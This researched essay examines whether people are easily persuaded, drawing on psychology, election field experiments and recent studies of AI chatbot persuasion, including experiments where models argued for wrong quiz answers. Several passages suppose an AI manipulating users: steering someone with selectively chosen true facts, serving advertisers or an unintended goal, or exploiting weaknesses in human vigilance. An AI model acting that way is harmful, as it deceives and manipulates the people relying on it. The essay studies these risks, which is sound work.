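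The *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* in Traditions of Conflict accepts that people are much less gullible than they are reputed to be, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Deception can still be common and successful when people are hard to fool, because even a careful listener will fall for a deception she has no way to tell from the truth.

### Believing by default

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues in his truth-default theory that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from somebody else. One reason to believe this is that people are poor at detecting lies. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 earlier reports and found that people told truths from lies 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements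 and only 47% of the lies, so they leaned towards belief.

Levine thinks this tendency to believe others is sensible because most people rarely lie. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that he published with two colleagues in 2010, about 60% reported telling no lies in the previous day, while 5% of respondents accounted for roughly half of all lies. If nine statements in ten are honest, someone with average skill at detecting lies would judge about 60% of statements correctly, and someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. But believing everything works only while liars are scarce, and it gives no protection against a speaker who lies whenever it helps.

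Sperber and colleagues argue that people could not notice a reason for suspicion unless they were already monitoring for one. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another but still watch a little for anyone who might bump into them. They also dispute the evidence that people automatically believe what they are told. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", followed by a signal saying whether each was true. When a distraction interrupted the signal, people tended to remember false statements as true. However, knowing that a Monishna is not a star is useless. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

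Both accounts predict that people will accept most of what they hear unless there are warning signs. A persuader who knows the usual signs can try to avoid them all. People may then believe him but still decide against what he wants.

### Repetition

People also rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled the experiments in 2010 and found an effect of 0.39 to 0.53 standard deviations. If ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen repeated statement would seem truer than a randomly chosen new one 61% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who could give the correct answer when asked directly.

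Trouche and colleagues may have found the same effect in their experiments, where people gave more weight to advice when it was a number they had already seen. An AI can easily repeat a claim many times, wording it differently each time. But most of the gain comes with the second exposure, the effect shrinks over a month, and one study of social and political opinions found none. Familiarity also helps whichever side repeats itself, so it could widen a steering range, but the effect is much too small to bring the range near 100 points.

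### Groups and authorities

Pressure from other people produces some of the largest effects in social psychology. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines matched a fourth. Everyone else in the room was working for him and, on certain rounds, gave the same wrong answer. The real participants agreed with the group on about a third of those rounds, although people answering alone almost never made a mistake. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with Swiss students in 2023 and found the same rate, 33%, which fell to 25% when students were paid for correct answers.

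Asch's result amounts to a steering range of roughly 33 points on a question that people could answer by looking. Producing it required a roomful of people who all gave the same wrong answer. When one of them disagreed, agreement with the majority fell to between 5% and 10%. Even a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer reduced it considerably. An AI could imitate a crowd with many online accounts, but a single friend who says "that looks wrong to me" might remove most of the pressure. The AI could avoid such dissent by keeping the conversation private, but it would then have no crowd.

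Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s come closer to steering people against their own wishes. An experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake, as the man protested. In the best-known version, 65% of participants went up to the maximum of 450 volts. In a version where the man asked to continue and the experimenter said to stop, nobody continued. The difference of about 65 percentage points is very large for an act that visibly distressed many participants.

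Obedience depended heavily on the situation. In 2014, Alexander Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% obeyed fully. The rate fell to about 20% when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and to 10% when two actors posing as participants refused to go on. In a partial replication in 2009, Jerry Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. By then 70% were ready to go further, compared with 82.5% who continued past that point in Milgram's version. A later study of Milgram's archive found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse, so the 65% who obeyed fully in his best-known version probably overstates how many would knowingly hurt someone.

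An AI that talks to people through a screen resembles the telephone version of Milgram's obedience experiment more than the original. People would be more likely to obey it if it spoke with the authority of an employer or a government, and less likely if they could see someone else refuse.

### Fraud victims

Fraud is the most direct challenge to Mercier's view that people guard their important decisions, because the victims lose real money. David Burnes and colleagues used surveys to estimate in 2017 that roughly one in 18 older Americans falls victim each year. That is millions of people, many of them careful and of sound mind. But fraud is far from near-certain persuasion, since most older people receive many fraudulent calls and messages in a year and about 17 in 18 lose nothing.

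Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that some fraudsters tell absurd stories on purpose. An email about a Nigerian fortune puts off everyone who would have become suspicious later, so the fraudster doesn't waste hours on people who will never pay. AI weakens this incentive because it can hold those conversations at almost no cost. Fraudsters could then tell plausible stories and talk at length with doubtful people. More of those people would probably pay, though the low success rate of fraud today doesn't show how many.

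### Whether the checks work on a machine

A cue is informative when only those who deserve trust can easily produce it. Mercier gives the example of a gazelle that jumps on the spot in front of wild dogs. The dogs are right to take this seriously, because a sick or injured gazelle couldn't do it. A clear, detailed and well-referenced letter used to work similarly, since the writer needed either knowledge or a lot of time to write one, but a language model can now write one in seconds for any position.

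Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that fluent, confident AI text seems trustworthy whether or not it is. He thinks readers still notice automatically when a claim clashes with what they know, but that polished text makes them more inclined to ignore the clash. To show that polished text can be inaccurate, he cites a check of research proposals that a leading model wrote without access to the literature, in which 44.5% of the references were fabricated. His paper is theoretical, and he says that nobody has yet tested vigilance as a measurable disposition, especially in cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

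Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, offer some evidence that people still check the content of what they are told. They had GPT-4 write three dialogues about exercise and mental health in the same style and at the same length, and gave each of 99 Polish students one to read. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the credibility of the accurate dialogue 5.30, compared with 3.73 for one claiming that exercise detoxifies the brain and can completely replace psychotherapy for clinical depression, and 3.36 for one claiming that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign the nerves.

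So good prose alone did not convince the students. But they rated the two pseudoscientific versions only slightly below the middle of the scale, and the small difference between those two could be chance. Students who scored higher on intellectual humility, meaning awareness that their own views might be wrong, found the false versions less credible, but humility was not linked to ratings of the accurate one. These correlations are rough, with only 33 students per version. The model had also been asked to write obvious nonsense. A model trying to mislead would choose false claims that readers could not check, and people are much worse at spotting those in conversation, as a later section describes.

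Competence is harder to judge. The four-year-old's rule of trusting whoever has been right so far favours AI, because a model answers thousands of everyday questions correctly. Sperber and colleagues defend people's reliance on Google in this way, arguing that people adopted it because it worked and still treat it as tentative. But someone who is reliable on Japanese prints in general may be much less reliable when selling one. Likewise, people could come to trust an assistant because it helps with recipes and spreadsheets, and then trust it on a question where somebody has paid for a particular answer.

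The AI's interests are the hardest thing to judge. A listener can allow for a car salesman's obvious motive, but a model may be serving its user, the company that runs the website, the company that trained it, or a goal that nobody intended. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, add that models don't face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that deter people from lying. They also warn that if developers train models on what succeeds with human readers, the models might find weaknesses in people's vigilance that the developers don't understand.

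The companies do have reputations, and a firm with hundreds of millions of users would suffer heavily if people caught its assistant lying for advertisers. This protects people from crude deception by well-known products, but does little against an anonymous fraudster's chatbot or steering too subtle for anyone to notice. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's book, describes how people learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting others and sometimes discovering that their trust was misplaced. They can't learn this way from a persuader if they never discover that it misled them.

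### A barrier and a way in

Mercier now prefers to call these checks "open vigilance" because he thinks their main purpose is to let people accept what others know. The checks also act as a barrier, which explains why people move only about a fifth of the way toward a stranger's unsupported claim, and Mercier expects them to blunt most advertising and propaganda. But he also says a good argument produces the most dramatic changes of mind, and a capable AI might be able to supply one in every case.

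Sperber and colleagues show how a speaker can use listeners' own checks to persuade them. In their example, Andy doubts that his friend Steve has a girlfriend, and would disagree if Barbara simply told him that Steve has one. She instead mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy can accept this from her or confirm it from memory, and it makes the conclusion he was resisting look likely. An AI with wide knowledge could look for such facts for almost any listener, and each one could be true. The 30 accurate but selected items in the previous section's example would pass the plausibility check in the same way. Only doubts about the speaker's motives would prompt the listener to ask what was missing.

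Talking to an AI alone may also remove the safeguard of criticism from people who disagree. Sperber and colleagues argue that people are biased when they look for reasons for their own views but fairly careful when they judge other people's reasons. Groups whose members disagree but want the right answer therefore reason well, because the members criticise one another. A person who reasons only with someone on her own side tends to become more confident and more extreme. An AI could push her further in the direction she already leans by giving her reasons she has little wish to criticise.

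Openness to argument does not by itself give an AI a large steering range. Someone who judged arguments perfectly would accept sound ones and reject unsound ones, so an AI could not persuade her of the wrong answer to a logic puzzle once she had seen the proof. The range grows when both sides have good arguments, or when she can follow the reasoning but can't check the figures it relies on. The manager deciding whether to close a warehouse is usually in the second situation. She can see that falling demand and rising rent would justify closing it, but she can't find out in half an hour whether the forecasts are right.

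## Why mass campaigns move few people

The warehouse manager listens to the AI for half an hour because she has a decision to make, but few persuaders get that much attention. Mass persuasion, such as advertising, election campaigns and propaganda, sends one message to many people, and it has to work while they are cooking, driving or waiting for a video to start. Researchers have tested it for decades, often in real elections, so their studies are the best record of what professional persuaders achieve outside a laboratory.

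### What a message loses on the way

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as a series of steps. A person first has to notice and understand a message. She then accepts or rejects it, and she rejects it mainly when she knows enough to see that it conflicts with her values. Later, when she answers a pollster or votes, she draws on whatever considerations come to mind. A message she accepted in September has no effect in November if she has forgotten it, and little effect if ten other considerations come to mind as well.

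The losses at these steps multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign shows an advertisement to 100,000 voters and 40% notice it. Of those, 10% accept a point they didn't already believe, and 25% of that group still have it in mind on election day. For 10% of those who do, the point outweighs all other considerations and changes their vote. The campaign wins 100 votes, or 0.1% of the people it targeted. If the opposite message worked equally well in the other direction, the steering range would be about 0.2 percentage points.

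If the advertisement were so convincing that everyone who noticed it accepted its point, the campaign would win 1,000 votes, which is still only 1%. Doubling the campaign's success at each of the four stages would win 1,600. Because 60% of voters never notice the advertisement, a better argument alone could not move more than 40% of voters.

Zaller also saw that the first two steps work against each other. People who follow politics closely receive most messages but know enough to reject the unwelcome ones. People who ignore politics would be easier to convince but rarely hear the messages. If attentive people receive 90% of messages and accept 5% of those, while inattentive people receive 10% and accept half, the attentive accept about 4.5% of all messages and the inattentive 5%. People in between, who might receive half and accept 30% of those, are the most easily moved, accepting 15% of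 all messages. A persuader who could hold the attention of people who normally ignore politics would therefore meet little resistance from them.

### What contact from a campaign achieves

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts randomly selected voters by post, by phone or on the doorstep, and researchers compare their voting intentions with those of the voters it didn't contact. Without random selection, the campaign might choose people who were already leaning towards its candidate.

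The averages for the existing studies depend heavily on the type of election and on when researchers measured the effect. The last column gives the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well.

| Type of election and timing | Average effect on the vote (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
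| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary, in which a party chooses its candidate | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure, in which voters decide on a law | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

In the first row, contact shortly before a general election wins over about one voter in 800, which Kalla and Broockman consider effectively zero. The estimate for primaries is large but very rough, as its wide interval shows.

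Kalla and Broockman's own experiments mostly rule out the possibility that the average effect is weak only because voters miss the message, for example by throwing a letter away unread. In these experiments, the campaign's canvassers spoke to people at their front doors. They asked each voter which issue mattered most to her, then explained the candidates' records on it, while a comparison group had a conversation without the persuasive part. In the experiments measured within two months of the 2016 election, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. When Kalla and Broockman pooled their studies with earlier ones of phone calls and doorstep visits, the average effect was 0.58 points, also indistinguishable from zero.

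The same organisation's canvassers did persuade voters in a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where they raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. Kalla and Broockman think general elections differ because nearly everyone can rely on a party label, and by the last weeks voters have already heard whatever they care to remember. Television advertisements for Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, fit this pattern. They raised his support by about five points many months before the election, and the gain disappeared within a week.

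The experiments measure the effect of one more contact, which is almost zero near a general election. This isn't because opposing campaigns cancel each other out, since a rival campaign doesn't know which voters the researchers selected and can't respond only to them. Rival messages still matter, because voters who have already heard both sides have less to learn from either.

There are exceptions. In a summary written for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that their partner organisation, Working America, ran early experiments to find which kinds of voters responded, then sent canvassers to them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polling and intuition. The researchers measured this with a weaker design than their main experiments and warn that such exceptions may be flukes. If the exceptions are real,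 an AI that ran thousands of small experiments might find persuadable voters more cheaply.

### How little one advertisement differs from another

People who believe in very persuasive AI often expect the right message to work much better than an average one. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message* (2020), looked for such differences during the 2016 presidential campaign. They ran 59 experiments over 29 weeks, with 49 real advertisements and about 34,000 Americans. Some people watched one or two campaign advertisements and others watched one for car insurance, so getting people to notice the advertisements was largely not a problem.

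On average, an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the second effect could be due to chance. The effects differed little whether the advertisement attacked or promoted someone, whether a candidate or an outside group paid, or whether the viewer was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only the experiments with statistically significant effects on favourability, readers would have seen four scattered results, some of them large, and might have invented theories to explain them.

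Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, reports similar evidence that other political messages tend to move people of different parties, ages and levels of education in the same direction by about the same amount. A message that fails with one group is therefore unlikely to work much better with another.

A larger archive shows more variation. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed every test, published or not, that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran on one commercial platform in 2018 and 2020. The archive included 146 experiments with 617 advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. The average advertisement shifted voting intentions by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The true effects of individual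 advertisements varied around these averages with standard deviations of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively.

It is common for one advertisement to be 50% more persuasive than another, and Hewitt and colleagues calculate that well-funded campaigns should spend over a tenth of their media budgets on testing. But none of the usual theories about what makes advertisements work, such as that they should use testimonials or provoke anger, reliably predicted which ones would work best from one election to the next.

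These figures also give a rough idea of what a machine could gain by searching for the best advertisement. If true effects follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 advertisements will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, which is about 1.8 points in the presidential race and about 7 in the 2018 races. Both estimates are optimistic, because respondents had just watched the advertisement and because identifying the best one would take an enormous number of viewers. The calculation can't cover messages unlike any in the archive, which an AI might write. But choosing the best of many messages like those professionals already produce would gain a campaign very little in a presidential election.

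Effects measured outside surveys are even smaller. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised field experiment with advertisements that received more than 1.1 million impressions, and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

### Where mass media has moved people further

Television news seems to have a larger effect than advertising. Fox News began broadcasting in 1996, and by 2000 only some American cable companies carried it, for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared more than 9,000 towns and estimated in 2007 that the channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Many people in the towns that got the channel never watched it, so the effect on viewers must have been larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of the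 viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican, depending on how they counted the audience.

People watch a cable channel more when it has a low number. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used this fact in 2017 to estimate that without Fox News the Republican vote share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. The 2008 figure comes from a simulation, so it is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how people choose what to watch.

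In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week. After a month, these viewers were about five points more likely than the other Fox viewers to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and about seven points more likely to support voting by mail. Two months later, when most had gone back to their old viewing habits, most of the differences had faded.

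David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages with and without reception of RTLM, the radio station that urged Hutus to kill Tutsis in 1994, and attributed about 10% of participation in the genocide to its broadcasts. Gordon Danning questioned whether radio coverage maps can support this conclusion. Scott Straus interviewed convicted killers and found that most described being recruited face to face by neighbours and local officials. Those recruiters may have listened to RTLM, so the station's share of the blame is very hard to isolate.

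Studies of German radio come closest to measuring how far broadcasts can move people in both directions. Maja Adena and colleagues found that better radio reception reduced the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled the stations. The Nazis took over the stations in early 1933, and their own broadcasts undid this effect within about a month. But later antisemitic propaganda worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and it reduced support for the Nazis' message in places without one.

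In all these cases people heard the same outlet for many hours over weeks or years, and heard few rival outlets. Regular Fox viewers could have changed channel but mostly didn't, and the CNN experiment worked by paying them to switch. A single rival can also have a large effect. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that access to it cut the vote for the government's party by about nine percentage points.

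These effects are large for campaigns, and some may have changed who governed a country, but they fall far short of near-certain persuasion. Watching seven hours of CNN a week for a month did not change most Fox viewers' opinions, and even a state monopoly on radio failed in places whose traditions conflicted with the message.

### The cost of getting someone to talk

A chatbot, too, can persuade voters only if they receive its message, which is the first step in Zaller's model. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with ordinary campaign material on both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. In the first experiment, 5,198 Americans either talked to a chatbot, watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining his views, or watched an unrelated video. The topic was whether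 undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents.

The chatbot and the video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. A second experiment covered three policies and used 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements, and the chatbot again had no advantage. So a double-digit shift after a conversation with AI doesn't by itself show unusual persuasive power, since a video can produce the same shift in the same kind of survey. Opinions on a single policy also move much more easily than votes for a presidential candidate.

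This parity may already be out of date. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that conversations with newer models raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Participants in both projects had already agreed to take a survey, so nobody had to persuade them to start the conversation.

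In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts for $199.74, and 55 people sent the chatbot at least one message. When the researchers offered $1 for taking part, 59% of those who opened the chat still said nothing, and only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement sent two or more messages.

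On these figures, advertising to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million real conversations. If each conversation moved support by a lasting five points, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people it targeted. Even a chatbot that persuaded everyone it spoke to would win over only 0.9% of the targeted adults. That could still decide a close election, as a later section discusses, but nearly all of those adults would have made their choice without talking to the chatbot.

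Chen and colleagues put the cost of each persuaded voter at $48 to $74 for a chatbot and $100 for video advertisements. This comparison depends on an assumption that strongly favours the chatbot. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The result is quite different with other assumptions:

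| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisements, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbot, cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for the chatbot (as published) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for the chatbot | About $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | About $7 | About $340 to $530 |

Some difference in treatment is fair, because a person who chooses to talk to a chatbot pays closer attention than someone waiting for a video. But the people who answered the Meta advertisements engaged less than the survey participants did, so the chatbot would probably lose part of its effect too. Making the conversation cheaper would not help much, since the computing cost only about five cents and nearly all the money went on finding people who would talk. Chen and colleagues did not test other uses of AI, such as filling social media with persuasive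 posts, which do not require people to agree to a conversation.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Unlike a television advertisement, a chatbot can tailor its message to each voter and answer objections. Doorstep canvassers can do both too, yet near a general election they change almost no votes. If generic messages and unanswered objections were the main reason campaigns fail, canvassing should have worked much better than direct mail.

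Canvassers are an imperfect comparison for chatbots because they work from a script, know far less than a language model, and usually leave after a few minutes. Conversation can also work well on other kinds of questions. In 2016, Broockman and Kalla reported that a ten-minute doorstep talk in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. So a chatbot's advantages may matter a lot when people have not settled their views, but very little when they have a party to follow.

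It is harder to settle whether loyalty would defeat a better persuader. Druckman explains that a message can fail for two reasons. Voters may be protecting their side, in which case better arguments wouldn't move them. Or they may want to be right but have heard nothing new or convincing, in which case a more capable persuader might succeed. Field experiments with ordinary campaign scripts can't show which reason applies. Even in the second case, the limit on persuading a rational listener in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model still applies, because a voter who starts out nearly certain is far from her threshold for switching.

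Campaigns are also likely to keep facing opposing messages. Jones and Bergen suggest that AI-written content for the two sides may cancel out. This is plausible in an election, where both parties can buy similar models, but less so when one side has a much better model or the other side doesn't know that anyone is trying to persuade the voter.

Of these limits, attention is the most likely to change. It constrains a campaign that has to recruit strangers, but not a company whose assistant people already use. Many of those users would never click on a political advertisement, and on Zaller's account they have the fewest defences against a political message. But they come to the assistant for help with other things. If it raised politics uninvited, people would become suspicious, and if it waited to be asked, it would mostly discuss politics with people who were already interested.

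If most people relied on a single assistant for news and advice and rarely checked what it said against other sources, they would be more like radio listeners under one-party control than voters in a contested election. The studies of Fox News and German radio suggest that effects of several percentage points, and perhaps more, would be realistic. They give no reason to expect the near-total control that a foregone conclusion requires, though broadcasters, unlike an assistant, could not respond to their listeners.

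In a private decision, such as whether to approve a payment at work, an employee has no party label to follow and no rival campaign warning her about the request. She is more like a voter in a primary or a ballot measure, where persuasion works better, and she may already be talking to the persuader as part of her job. Weak results from general elections are therefore good evidence against the claim that AI could easily swing whole electorates, but much weaker evidence about what it could do to one person who is undecided and listening.

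## How far one conversation with a chatbot moves people

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to chat, so the participants are already listening. Until 2025, the results gave little reason to think that AI was more persuasive than people.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI persuaders directly with human ones. The average difference was effectively zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). But the individual estimates differed far more than chance would explain, and many came from outdated conditions. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven, people read a single fixed message and could not reply. The search for studies ended in May 2025.

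The human competition was often weak too. For a tougher test, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) put Llama 3.1 405B, an open model Meta released in 2024, into 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters in *This House Debates AI*. Raters who saw anonymised debates gave the model the win 51.2% of the time, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. The result puts the model roughly level with skilled people at impressing raters, which is a different skill from changing an opponent's mind.

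### Steering people towards right and wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz to test persuaders. Each quiz taker answered ten questions with two possible answers, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for being right. Some worked alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either a person who earned money for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 AI model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

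The study reports how often people went along with the persuader in each case, so the steering range can be calculated. The figures for DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, come from a second experiment and cover only the trivia and illusion questions.

| Persuader | Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | Chose it when the persuader argued against it | Steering range (points) |
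|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 54.3% | 34.3 |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 64.6% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 65.3% | 26.6 |
| Paid humans, same questions as DeepSeek | 89.8% | 71.8% | 18.0 |

These ranges are approximate. Liu and colleagues also report the share of correct answers, which implies a range of about 27 points for Claude and 16 for the paid humans. The two sets of figures should match, because agreeing with a persuader who argues for the right answer means answering correctly. In both sets, Claude's range is about 70% wider than the humans' and about a third of the way to a foregone conclusion. The questions also suited a persuader, since few people care deeply about a trivia answer and changing it cost them at most a small bonus.

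Each person faced ten questions, with the persuader's side chosen at random each time, so the quiz also gives some evidence on whether an AI fully controls a few people or partly influences many. Quiz takers went along with Claude on anywhere from 10% to 100% of questions, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If everyone had been equally likely to follow Claude, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 15 points, and about 2% of people would have followed it on all ten questions. Some people were therefore more easily led than others, but much of the spread looks like chance.

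Claude's lead over the paid human persuaders also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to roughly four on the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's efforts, her rate of going along with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Nothing similar happened with human persuaders. Liu and colleagues didn't plan this analysis in advance, but the result fits the idea that people can judge a speaker's reliability as long as they sometimes catch the speaker being wrong.

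### Voters in three elections

Quiz answers are easier to change than votes in a general election, where people have a party to follow. Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates during the 2024 presidential race in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The American part had 2,306 participants, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers instructed it to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the person's views.

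*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the results, puts the American effect at two to three points on a 0–100 scale of candidate preference after three rounds of messages. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Discussing policy persuaded people more than discussing personality, and the chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than supporters. *Studies* (The Star, 2025), an AFP news article, reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten. David Rand, a senior author of the research, told AFP that about one American in 25 changed their stated vote, compared with about one in ten Canadians and Poles, but that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

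Rand told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Persuasion is weakest in an American presidential race. The largest shift in Lin and colleagues' work, more than ten points, came from about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. This pattern resembles the one Kalla and Broockman found in door-to-door canvassing. If the chatbots for the two American candidates had been equally persuasive, a voter's final position would have differed by only four to six points on the scale depending on which one she talked to.

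### AI against champions and professionals

By the end of 2025, AI had beaten paid amateurs in a quiz and moved some voters, but nobody had tested it against large numbers of highly skilled, well-prepared persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did so in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026, revised November 2026). They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, funded the work.

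In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, held a typed conversation, and rated the position again. Software randomly matched each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as an active control, an AI that chatted about something unrelated to politics. Conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in the team's earlier research.

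The human persuaders grew stronger as the project went on. The best of them could choose their issues, research them in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Ordinary recruits from Prolific, a website for paid research participants | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
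| 56 elite debaters | World championship competitors, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| 43 debaters after coaching | Practised against the AI that had beaten them, reviewed their own records and saw what it would have said at key moments | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 career conversations; paid £140 an hour, with the issues a week in advance | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the uncoached debaters is 4.6 points, or 6.0 if the comparison uses only AI conversations from the same experiment. Either way, the AI outperformed every group. In the first two experiments, it moved people 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. The elite debaters moved people about two-thirds as much as the AI did, and the canvassers about half as much.

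Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much individual human persuaders differed in skill. Within a group, the standard deviation was only about 0.7 points, and no individual did better than the AI. The champions were only three or four points ahead of random laypeople and hardly differed from one another, so there seems to be little room for human talent in a short typed conversation with a stranger. The experiments couldn't have detected a talent like Lyndon Johnson's for persuading people in person.

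The comparison has other gaps, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, whereas a friend or family doctor would already have their trust. The software also stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply and, to keep out AI-written messages, from pasting in text. A canvasser who could paste in prepared answers would have been faster.

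### An advantage in volume

The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to depend on how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 59 words and took 110 seconds. Over six turns, a participant would have received roughly 1,750 words from the AI and 350 from a debater.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by making the AI write shorter messages and reply more slowly. They aimed to match the length and pace of the elite debaters, and the AI averaged 55 words a message with a delay of 92 seconds. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, about the same as the coached debaters, who were 4.1 points less persuasive. The test changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much each mattered. The models also hadn't been trained to argue in 55 words, and such training might improve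 them.

Whether AI is already a superhuman persuader depends on what "the same conditions" means. The AI beat everyone the researchers recruited when both sides had the same chat window and turn-taking rules, but it tied with the best of them when both had the same number of words and the same time to write them. The first comparison is more useful for predicting what AI will do, since no company or campaign would slow its chatbot down to be fair. The second helps explain how the AI succeeded in these experiments. It did about as well per word as a good debater, and it produced about five times as many words. People who expect near-certain persuasion often imagine a different kind of system, one that finds the few words that would persuade a particular person.

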